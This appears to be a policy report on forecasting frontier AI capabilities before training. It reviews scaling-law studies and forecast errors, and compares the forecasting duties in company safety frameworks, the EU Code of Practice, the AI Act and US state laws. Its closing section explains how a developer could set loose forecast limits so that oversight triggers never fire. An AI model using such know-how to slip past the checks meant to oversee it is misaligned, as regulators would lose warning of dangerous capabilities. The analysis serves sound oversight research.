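Meta showed the result for one test, a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC Challenge. It described the forecast as quite accurate and only slightly too low. Errors in this direction are the ones that matter for an alarm, because they mean the model did better than forecast. But Meta gave no forecast limit, so readers can't tell whether the result should have counted as a surprise.

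The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used a similar method for its OLMo models, with a series of small models that its researchers called a "ladder". Bhagia and colleagues reported in 2024 that a ladder using about 1% of the target models' compute had predicted the scores of two OLMo models to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that this approach needs the loss on the correct answer, which is easy to define when the test lists the possible answers. It is much less clear what to measure when the model has to write a program, because many different programs would work.

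Krajewski and colleagues at Apple also compared the two-step method with a direct one, which skips the loss and fits the score to compute. Its formula, −log(score) = A/C^α, is essentially the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding ability. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve benchmarks (standard tests). They fitted both methods to the runs that used less compute and predicted the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times more.

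In this comparison, the direct forecasts missed by about 1.5 points on average, and the two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used for the second step. Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method does worse because converting the predicted loss into a score magnifies errors in the loss prediction. Fitting the small models well did not guarantee a good forecast. On ARC Challenge, a two-step forecast fitted the small models better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the large models less accurately.

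Averages also hide differences between tests. In a fuller set of results for the direct formula, the average error was 2.0 points, but errors ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A developer that expected a 2-point error on every test would be overconfident about its maths forecasts.

### How the error grows with distance

A factor of 6.7 is a short extrapolation. Developers usually want to extrapolate much further, because a small run is only useful if it takes little compute.

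Suppose the pass rate on a single problem follows −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k), and a model with 1/1,000 of the planned compute solves the problem in 5% of attempts. The developer has estimated k as 0.10 but thinks it could be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.15. The table gives illustrative predicted pass rates.

| Compute, relative to the small model | k = 0.05 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.15 | Gap between highest and lowest |
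|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7% | 9% | 12% | 5 points |
| 100 times | 9% | 15% | 22% | 13 points |
| 1,000 times (the planned run) | 12% | 22% | 35% | 23 points |
| 10,000 times | 15% | 30% | 47% | 32 points |

The same uncertainty about k produces a gap of 5 points at ten times the compute and 23 points at a thousand times. A developer could easily be this unsure of k. Suppose it estimates k by comparing this small model with an even smaller one that used a tenth of the compute. In 500 attempts, the smaller model should succeed about 17 times (3.5%) if k is 0.05 and about 7 times (1.5%) if k is 0.15. If k is 0.10, it should succeed 11 or 12 times, but chance alone could easily produce 7 or 17 successes. More attempts would resolve the uncertainty for these two models, but would not show whether the formula still holds at a thousand times the compute.

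In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which the model writes out a solution rather than choosing one. They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and gave each model 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder set of competition problems. They set aside the result of the model trained with the most compute and predicted it from the results of models trained with less. On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when those models included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth when they allowed 10,000 attempts at each problem.

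Even within that range, the error for a single attempt levelled off at around 10% of −log(pass rate). If the true pass rate were 22%, the forecast would fall between about 19% and 26%. That is respectable, but it requires first training a model nearly large enough to be expensive itself.

Loss is easier to extrapolate than scores, but its extrapolations also become less reliable far from the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and successfully predicted the loss of one with 268 million. When they extended several independent fits much further, the predictions diverged. The fits were similar for the small models but had different values for the loss floor, the constant E in L = E + A/C^b, which determines most of the prediction far from the data.

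They also found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. With 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not estimate a scaling law reliably. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Large models are less sensitive, so a developer that tunes its small models carelessly will make them look worse than they should, and the improvement with size will look too steep. The forecast for the large model would then probably be too high, and the model would be less likely to exceed it, even if the developer did not intend to mislead.

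### Sudden gains

Loss falls smoothly as models scale up, but some test scores stay near zero and then rise sharply. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called abilities that follow this pattern emergent. If dangerous abilities follow it too, testing small models will give developers no warning of them.

In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score the test, or from having too few test questions to detect small improvements. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If it does each step correctly 50% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step, it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like almost no progress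 followed by a jump when researchers score only whole tasks.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, objected that a smoother measure doesn't explain the jump in the score people care about. This objection seems right for a notification rule. An attack on a computer network takes many steps, and a government worries about whether the whole attack works. If single steps improve smoothly, a developer can forecast the success rate of each step and multiply them, but the errors in those forecasts also multiply. If a developer forecast 80% success per step and the model achieved 90%, a ten-step attack would succeed 35% of the time instead of the forecast 11%.

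Hu and colleagues agreed with the other half of the argument, that some tests are too coarse. If a model succeeds once in 50,000 attempts, an ordinary test will record zero. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. They allowed up to about 100,000 attempts per problem. They found that small models that seemed to fail completely were improving steadily, with pass rates of around 1 in 100,000.

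"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" (2023) reports an experiment with two series of models, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion weights, in which the largest model's performance was predicted from the smaller ones. On a coding test, the forecast differed from the result by only 0.05%, but this was a single test of a model that was very small even by 2023 standards.

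PassUntil addresses the difficulty OpenAI had with the hardest coding problems, which OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 forecast. The method is practical for short programs that a computer can check in a second. But if each attempt at a hacking task took an hour, 100,000 attempts at one task would take more than eleven years of machine time, though a developer could run many attempts at once.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which the pass rate rose faster than their formula predicted. The improvement was smooth but sped up as the models grew, a pattern they called accelerated emergence. Even with finer measurement, a developer that extended the usual curve would forecast too low a score for the large model.

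### Right answers and wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as to the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's loss becomes a test score, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of the wrong answers.

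For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the choices. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower because it gives that answer twice the probability, but it gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for about 90% of ARC Challenge questions, the probability of the correct answer rose with compute with a correlation above 0.75. When they measured that probability as a share of the total for the available choices, only about 40% of the questions met that threshold. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy, the percentage of correct answers.

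These figures are for individual questions, and some of the irregularity averages out over a whole test, which is probably why Meta could forecast a score on this same benchmark. Less of it would average out on a short test, and tests of dangerous abilities are often short. This difficulty applies more to tests of knowledge, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, than to attacks on real systems, which don't come with a list of choices.

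### How often scores follow a trend

The successful forecasts might come from tests that happen to be easy to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

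The 39% figure probably underestimates the share of tasks on which a developer could predict performance. A task counted as predictable only if it followed a simple formula that becomes a straight line after a transformation of the loss. Some of the tasks that failed might be predictable with a better formula or finer measurement. In a related comparison, one apparent failure occurred because the models were too similar in loss for a trend to show. Krajewski and colleagues got usable forecasts on all twelve of their benchmarks from models trained in the same way on one mixture of data. When they trained a second set of models on a dataset poorly suited to code and maths, the models scored well above guessing on only eight benchmarks. They also fitted their formula without small models that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so their results provide little evidence about abilities that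 small models lack.

Small changes in the set-up can change the trend, which is more worrying for a notification rule. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found that three showed different trends in the two studies. On one, a test of common sense, scores rose cleanly as loss improved in one study but rose and fell in the other. The groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. A developer that changes its model design or how it presents the test between the small runs and the large one can't assume that its old curve still applies.

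Training data matters even more. The formula that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted to Pythia's results on GSM8K included a constant of about 2 for single attempts, which implied that no amount of compute would let a model solve more than about 14% (e^(−2)) of the problems on the first try. Krajewski and colleagues' largest models used at most about twice as much compute as the largest Pythia model, yet their reported errors on GSM8K imply that they solved roughly 58%. Krajewski and colleagues had included a set of mathematical reasoning problems in their training data. The groups also tested their models differently, which may explain part of the gap, but a forecast limit derived from the Pythia curve would have been useless to a developer that improved its data.

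Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, give another indication of how much the training method matters. They fitted a formula to versions of two Llama 2 models, using compute and the number of worked examples in the prompt to predict performance. For a larger Llama 2 model with about five times the compute, the predictions were off by 0.2 to 3.1 points on three types of task. For models from other companies, the largest error was 26 points, on common-sense questions, where the model did better than predicted.

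A developer knows its own data and methods, so its forecast errors should be closer to those for the larger Llama 2 model. But besides making the next model bigger, companies change its data, design and training method, often because they have found something that works better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability that their own approach depends on.

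### Forecasts made during training

Some of this uncertainty disappears if the developer can wait until training is under way. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would learn induction during a training run. Induction is the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and continue it in the same way. Before a model learns this, one of its components learns to look back at the preceding word, and Howe used that component's appearance as an early sign.

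Howe trained 30 copies of a very small model that differed only in their random starting point. The early sign appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. Howe calibrated a 300-step forecast interval on half of the runs, and it contained the true time in all 15 of the others. He then publicly preregistered the rule and tested it on new runs with a different model width or a different artificial language. The interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs and then in 9 of 10. A rule based on the training loss gave only 50 steps of warning.

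When Howe designed a language in which the early sign was useful for other reasons, the sign appeared in all ten runs of a model that could never acquire the ability. He had to combine it with a second sign to eliminate the false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the sign and the ability, so the original 975-step rule would have failed. Howe replaced it with a rule that scales with the time elapsed, which passed a further test on five new runs.

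Howe, the paper's only author, studied one simple ability and kept the record of his predictions in his own repository rather than with a third party. The method also needs a known early sign, and nobody has identified one for abilities such as assembling a complete cyber attack. A large developer typically trains its biggest model only once, so it can't calibrate an interval on 15 similar runs. Still, the study provides an example of registered forecasts with limits that were later checked, which is missing from nearly all the work on larger models. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors but no calibrated intervals.

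### What later training and extra computation add

Almost all of these results concern pretraining, so they don't cover gains from post-training, tools or longer computation when answering. Krajewski and colleagues note that later training can change the scores and may require different formulas.

The effect of later training on a small model can be a poor guide to its effect on a large one. Meta finished training Llama 3 models on practice problems from two maths tests. The model with 8 billion weights improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on the other test, while the model with 405 billion weights hardly improved at all. A developer that expected the large model to gain as much as the small one would have forecast too high a score. With reinforcement learning, the same method can produce a forecast that is too low, because a small model that never succeeds gets no rewards and learns little,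 while a larger one that succeeds occasionally may improve quickly.

Reinforcement learning does follow regular curves in some conditions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on AI chips. They found that with a stable training method, the score on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. With their own recipe, ScaleRL, they could forecast a run's performance at 100,000 chip-hours by extending the curve from the earlier part of the run.

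This is encouraging, but the forecast was made partway through a run and covers only problems of the same type as those in training. A government would also want to know whether training on one skill will produce another. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill arose without training on security tasks, so a curve for the trained skills would not have been enough to predict it. The ScaleRL experiments also showed that different methods level off at different scores, so a developer that switches to a better method can exceed the highest score it had forecast.

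Extra computation at the time of answering makes prediction harder still. The simplest way to use it is to let the model try again. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance. Two single-attempt forecasts that differ by less than one percentage point can therefore imply very different dangers from an attacker who can make 100 attempts and tell when one has worked.

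Krajewski and colleagues found a formula that predicts the pass rate on a coding test from training compute and the number of attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points on combinations they had not used in the fit. So a developer can forecast the benefit of repeated attempts, at least for short programs, if it sets the number of attempts in advance. The effect of tools is harder to forecast, because a developer may wait until after training to build the software that lets a model run a long hacking operation, and its customers may build something better later. The developer can choose the tools for the official test in advance, but the forecast then gives little information about what the model can do with tools that don't exist yet.

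### How wide an honest limit would be

For an ordinary benchmark, the limit could be fairly tight if the developer keeps the same data and training method, has a model trained with at least about a tenth of the planned compute, and forecasts a score that is already well above guessing in its smaller models. Krajewski and colleagues found an average error of 2 points for the direct formula, which implies a 95% limit about 4 points above the median if the errors follow a bell curve. For the two-step method, with an average error of about 4.5 points, the limit would be about 9 points above the median. Limits of 5 and 10 points would be safer because some benchmarks are much less predictable than others.

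A forecast for a short test needs a wider margin. The hypothetical cyber test used earlier had fifty tasks, which alone gives a standard error of about 7 points. Combining that with the error of the two-step method puts the limit about 15 points above the median. With a median of 40%, this gives the 55% limit in that example, which a developer could defend if the forecast covered only the effects of pretraining.

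Suppose the developer also expects to change its post-training, and thinks its estimate of the resulting gain could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. If 10 points is the standard deviation of that error, the limit rises to about 62%, and the score of 62% that exceeded the earlier limit no longer exceeds it. The 10 points are an assumption, but little published evidence supports a smaller number, so an outsider would find it hard to tell this honest limit from a loose forecast.

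For a dangerous ability that small models lack completely, the data barely constrain the limit. If a model with 1/1,000 of the planned compute fails a task 1,000 times in a row, its true pass rate could still be about 0.3%. From that rate, the formula gives a pass rate at full scale of 13% if the exponent k is 0.15, and 48% if it is 0.30. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted exponents between about 0.12 and 0.38 to maths problems, with the higher values applying to large numbers of attempts. A thousand failures don't show which exponent applies to this task. The developer could therefore honestly register a limit of 50%, and a model that went from never succeeding to succeeding almost half the time would not exceed it.

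The developer could narrow the forecast range by testing a larger intermediate model, predicting each step of the task separately, or sampling enough attempts to find rare successes. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute succeeds 5% of the time, the exponents in the table give a range of only 7% to 12% for the full run. But that model costs a tenth as much as the final one, and the developer would have to train it before registering the forecast. The range also excludes gains from reinforcement learning and new tools.

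## What safety policies and rules ask developers to forecast

No major safety policy or law appears to require developers to predict a particular model's test scores before training it. Several require something close to a forecast, such as a date, an amount of compute or an informal judgment. How useful each would be for judging whether a capability gain is a surprise depends on whether it covers a particular training run, whether it is numerical, who receives it, and what happens if it is wrong.

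### Company policies

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI gave a dedicated team the task of forecasting how risks would develop, so that the company had time to prepare safeguards. The team was to report to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Some of the safeguards depended on the forecasts. OpenAI promised to tighten security once a model had reached the High tier or was "forecasted to reach" it, and made a similar promise about the Critical tier.

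A promise like this needs a forecast for a particular model. But the framework gave no format for the forecast and no probability at which the promise took effect, so it was unclear whether a 30% chance of reaching High counted. The forecasts also stayed inside the company. If one was too low, the safeguards would come late, and OpenAI had no duty to tell anyone about the error.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on testing whether a model has reached the High or Critical capability threshold. It doesn't require a numerical prediction before training, but one would make it easier to follow the rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. To follow that rule, OpenAI has to suspect that a model will be Critical before it finishes building it. In Astra's case, the suspicion came from tests in August 2026.

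Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for short-term forecasts. Under version 2, from October 2024, the company ran a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested, and also after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more operations. In each round, staff made "informal forecasts" of how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next round.

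These forecasts only helped the company judge whether a model that tested safely below a risk tier could cross it in the months before the next round of tests. The company made each forecast after it had trained and tested the model, and the forecast didn't have to be a number. The policy set no penalty for a wrong forecast, which the next tests would correct.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, moved much of this material into Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers also examine. The reports have a "Looking forward" section, which calls for the company's plans but not for a capability forecast. A plan to improve security by the autumn presumably reflects some view of what models will be able to do by then. Readers can't infer that view from the plan, because a cautious company and a company that expects a very strong model might make the same one.

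Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, uses early warning tests with an alert threshold below the dangerous level of capability. Crossing the threshold is meant to warn the company that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In the first version, the company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

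An alert threshold implies a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a score of 60% on some test marks the dangerous level and the company sets the alert at 45%. The company is assuming that the score will rise by no more than 15 points between rounds of testing. If the model scores 40% in one round and 65% in the next, it reaches the dangerous level without any warning, because the score rose 25 points, 10 more than the company assumed.

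An outsider who knew both thresholds and both scores could detect this failure without seeing an internal forecast, which makes the alert threshold a more useful test than an informal forecast. But this test reveals only jumps that cross the whole gap between the thresholds. A rise from 10% to 44% would not trigger the alert, even though it would be much larger than the company had allowed for.

### The European Union's estimates of timelines

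The EU's Code of Practice has the most explicit forecasting duty. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they assess and manage severe risks. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires each company to include an estimate of when it reasonably foresees having a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached.

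The company makes a separate estimate for each risk for which it has defined tiers. The Code names four risks for which every signatory must define them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached, so the company always has a next tier to forecast. If OpenAI also uses its Preparedness Framework tiers for the Code, it would now need a cyber tier above Critical, because it has placed Astra at Critical.

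The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and the company must justify them and set out its assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI gave much less in its public warnings about "upcoming models". The regulator can also question the company's assumptions and reasoning. If a company assumes its compute will stay flat next year while it is building a larger data centre, the estimate is hard to defend as what it "reasonably" foresees.

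However, the measure doesn't require a confidence level. A company that forecasts "between six and eighteen months" might give that range a 50% chance of being right, or a 95% chance. If the model crosses the tier after four months, the forecast was wrong either way, but the miss is a surprise only if the company was 95% confident. A company that submits a full distribution avoids this ambiguity.

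The estimate is for when the company will "have" a model above the tier, so a model it uses only internally should count. This is an advantage over rules that apply only from release, which miss internal use such as in the weeks before Claude Mythos Preview was announced.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, receives the full, unredacted document within five business days of the company's final approval. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. EU confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives, though the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, only under an agreement that protects it.

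The Code also doesn't cover every major developer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its listed signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU without signing must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, which need not include this kind of estimate.

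### Why a date is a poor substitute for a score

A timeline estimate predicts when some model will cross a tier, but not which model or by how much. Suppose a company's models have reached the second of four cyber tiers, and it plans to finish one model in March and a larger one in September. It gives the March model a 10% chance of going above the second tier, and the September model a 60% chance if the March model doesn't. The chance of having a model above the second tier by September is therefore 10% plus 60% of the remaining 90%, or 64%.

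The company could report this to the AI Office as a distribution, with 10% by March and 64% by September. It needed a forecast for each training run to calculate this, and a trigger based on surprise would use those separate forecasts. The AI Office might see them in the justification, but the measure doesn't specifically require the company to include them.

Suppose more chips arrive early and the company finishes its larger model in March, six months sooner than expected. The model goes above the second tier, as it probably would have in September, and its capabilities don't surprise the engineers. A rule that treated the early date as a surprise would mistake a change in chip supply for an unexpected capability gain.

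The opposite error, missing a real surprise, is more dangerous. Suppose the larger model finishes in September as planned but reaches the fourth tier instead of the third. The company estimated only when a model would exceed the second tier, so the result is consistent with what it told the AI Office, even though the model skipped a tier of danger. A jump within a tier would also go unnoticed.

Astra is the obvious test case. From February 2026, the next cyber tier in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was Critical. If OpenAI used those tiers and followed the measure, the AI Office should have had an estimate of when the company would have a Critical model. Comparing that estimate with August 2026 would show whether Astra came early, but not whether this was because OpenAI had underestimated Astra or because it had trained the model sooner than planned.

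The Code also requires a company to give the AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report must describe, at a high level, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of future versions and more advanced models may differ. The Code doesn't require a predicted score, so an estimate that "the next version will be better at long programming tasks" would probably be enough, and nearly any improvement would fit it.

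Companies must also use the same report to describe important changes in the wider risk picture. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. A regulator could in principle use a new scaling law to make its own forecast, but it would also need to know the planned compute and have some way to link the scaling law to dangerous abilities.

### What happens when an estimate is wrong

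The Code sets no penalty for an inaccurate estimate. One of its recitals (introductory statements that guide how to read it) adds that the AI Office will understand information about future developments as "subject to change". This is reasonable for a business plan, since a company shouldn't be in breach for postponing a training run. But a forecast used to test whether a capability gain is a surprise has to stay fixed after the company has stated it.

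Measure 1.3 requires companies to keep the framework up to date, including the estimates. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The AI Office should therefore end up with a series of dated estimates that the company can replace but can't withdraw, which is close to a registered forecast. If a company brought its estimate forward by a year just before announcing a powerful model, there would be a record of the change.

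Nobody is required to use this evidence, though. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed materially different capabilities. An unexpected jump in capabilities would often qualify, but so would one that the company had predicted correctly. The reassessment covers whether the framework suits the company's models and whether the company has followed it, but the company doesn't have to compare its old estimates with what happened.

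Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report when something has seriously weakened its case that a model's risks are acceptable. Each company lists in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail. The Code doesn't require a company to include the upper limit of its own forecast in that list, but a company could do so, for example by listing a cyber score above 55%. Model Reports also begin only when a model goes on the market, so the procedure wouldn't cover an unexpected gain in a model that is still internal.

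Commitment 9, on serious incidents, has the strictest deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, all of which involve harm. The Code also covers near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. An unexpected gain in hacking ability is probably neither a harm of this kind nor a near miss.

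A poor forecast could still matter under two of the Code's provisions. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible later gains in capability and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose models keep crossing tiers earlier than forecast should presumably need a wider margin. A company must also act before continuing if it can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable. Both provisions change what the company does about its own model, but neither results in a notice that an estimate has failed.

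The AI Act allows fines, but they would punish dishonesty or missing information more easily than a mistaken forecast. The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that these requests are binding and that companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

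An honest estimate that turned out to be wrong is unlikely to count as misleading. A company would run a much greater risk of a fine if the AI Office asked for its internal forecasts and it supplied different ones. The power to request those forecasts may matter more than the estimate, because it could expose a gap between what the company expected and what it reported. According to Mondaq, the first requests on safety covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq does not list forecasts.

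The AI Office would also need people who could judge such material. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the office had no one whose job was to follow developments at the frontier. They called for a technical foresight unit and for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. If the office lacks such staff, a company could submit a carefully justified estimate that no one there seriously questions.

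### Pooling the estimates of several companies

The Code allows a company's estimate to draw on forecasts it makes with other developers. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, discussed how to do this in March 2026. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, published by the digital policy project CADE, participants considered combining the companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry.

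The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and its safety discussion covered monitoring models in use and clauses that let a company take more risk when a competitor has released an unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no further work on forecasts.

A pooled forecast has clear advantages. A company may give a franker estimate if competitors can't tell which one it supplied, and errors in different directions partly cancel out. A government deciding when to strengthen hospital networks against AI-assisted attacks also has little need to know which company reaches the relevant capability first.

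A forecast of when the first model will cross a capability tier depends heavily on how the developers' estimates are combined. Suppose five companies each estimate a 20% chance of crossing the next cyber tier within a year. The average is 20%, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company crosses is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, that chance could be as low as 20%. An industry forecast that reports only the average could therefore badly understate the chance that such a model arrives within the year.

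A pooled forecast is much less useful for judging whether one company misunderstood its own model. If four companies expect to cross the tier in two years and the fifth expects to cross it in three months, the fifth company's model will look like a surprise against the average even though the company expected it. Pooling hides the private knowledge that made the developer's own forecast attractive, though governments might still use a pooled figure as one part of a trigger.

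### Notices based on planned compute

The AI Act itself asks developers for a forecast about individual training runs, but of a run's compute rather than its capabilities. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached. Because developers reserve chips long in advance, they will usually know that a run will reach the threshold before training finishes, and often before it starts.

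Unlike the timeline estimate, this notice concerns a particular model, depends on a number, and goes to the Commission. If a company doesn't send it, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the company. But developers can predict compute more easily than any other part of their plan, and the notice doesn't have to include the capabilities they expect that compute to produce.

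The threshold is also becoming less useful for telling models apart. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model had already used nearly four times that many in 2024. If a company sends the Commission a notice for every large model, the Commission learns little from the notices about which one might be unusually dangerous.

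A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. If it does so before training, it has to predict what the model will be able to do, so in this one situation the Act could produce a real forecast of capability. The developer would gain from making the forecast low, so the model would be more likely to exceed it than to exceed a limit set under a rule that rewards a high one. Leading developers have little use for the exception, however, because their newest models are plainly among the most capable.

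The notice also affects when the Commission sees a timeline estimate. Companies that have signed the Code must finalise their framework within four weeks of an Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If a developer sends the notice before a three-month training run begins, the AI Office could have the framework while most of the training is still to come. That would be early enough for a pre-training forecast, or nearly one, but the estimate would still be about the company's models in general.

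California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also counts planned compute, covering developers that have started training a model and have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require developers to include predictions of a model's abilities, made before training, in any of these documents.

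California's SB 53 doesn't require a capability forecast, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a developer whose voluntary forecast turned out to be wrong, if the developer could show how it had reached the number. It might not protect a developer that published a forecast its own engineers had rejected. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, doesn't require a capability forecast either.

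### Proposals to share the expected capability before training

Governments have come closest to requiring advance disclosure through rules about planned training. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report both current and planned work on the largest models. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, including plans for the next six months. The order was revoked in January 2025. Under the order, the government would have learned from these reports that a large training run was coming, but its main evidence about dangerous abilities would have come from tests of the models.

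Belfield's proposal would add the missing forecast of capability. Before a training run, the developer would tell its home government how capable it expects the resulting model to be. The forecast would still need a number to serve as a test of surprise, since "approaching the threshold" could describe a model that ends up just below the threshold or just above it.

The Seoul commitments, on which Belfield relies, call for companies to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". They don't require companies to record their expectations as numbers, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide when an early assessment is worthwhile. Belfield is probably right that companies have the necessary information, though it may be scattered across budgets, test plans and the expectations of individual engineers.

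Newer commitments put more emphasis on warning others. In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to provide early warnings and disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their most advanced models.

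A company could give such a warning before training, if it expects the model to be dangerous, or afterwards, if it is alarmed by the test results. BetaKit reports no commitment to predict capabilities and notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the pledge. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not signed it.

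## Why a developer may forecast loosely

None of these rules yet asks for a forecast limit. If a government did require one, the developer would be choosing the number that decides whether it has to send a notice. The argument that it would set the number too high has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer sets the forecast limit.
2. An exceedance costs the developer something, such as a delayed release, an investigation or bad publicity.
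3. A high limit costs the developer nothing.
4. So the developer sets the limit higher than it really expects the result to be.

In this simple case, let F(u) be the probability that the developer really assigns to a score of u or lower, and let K be the loss from an exceedance. The expected loss from registering the limit u is K × [1 − F(u)], which falls as u rises. Suppose the developer's belief is a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The honest 95% limit is then 66.4, with an expected loss of 5% of K. A limit of 80 cuts this to about 0.1% of K. If the test has a top score of 100, a limit of 100 cuts it to zero.

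All three premises are open to question. A government could take away part of the developer's choice, for example by fixing the limit at 15 points above the developer's median forecast, but the developer could then raise its median. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or its contractor produce the forecasts instead of the company. It would run AI forecasting models with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes to estimate the probability of specific disasters, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. Companies would still have a reason to hide information from the models, so Abaluck also proposes severe penalties for wilful concealment.

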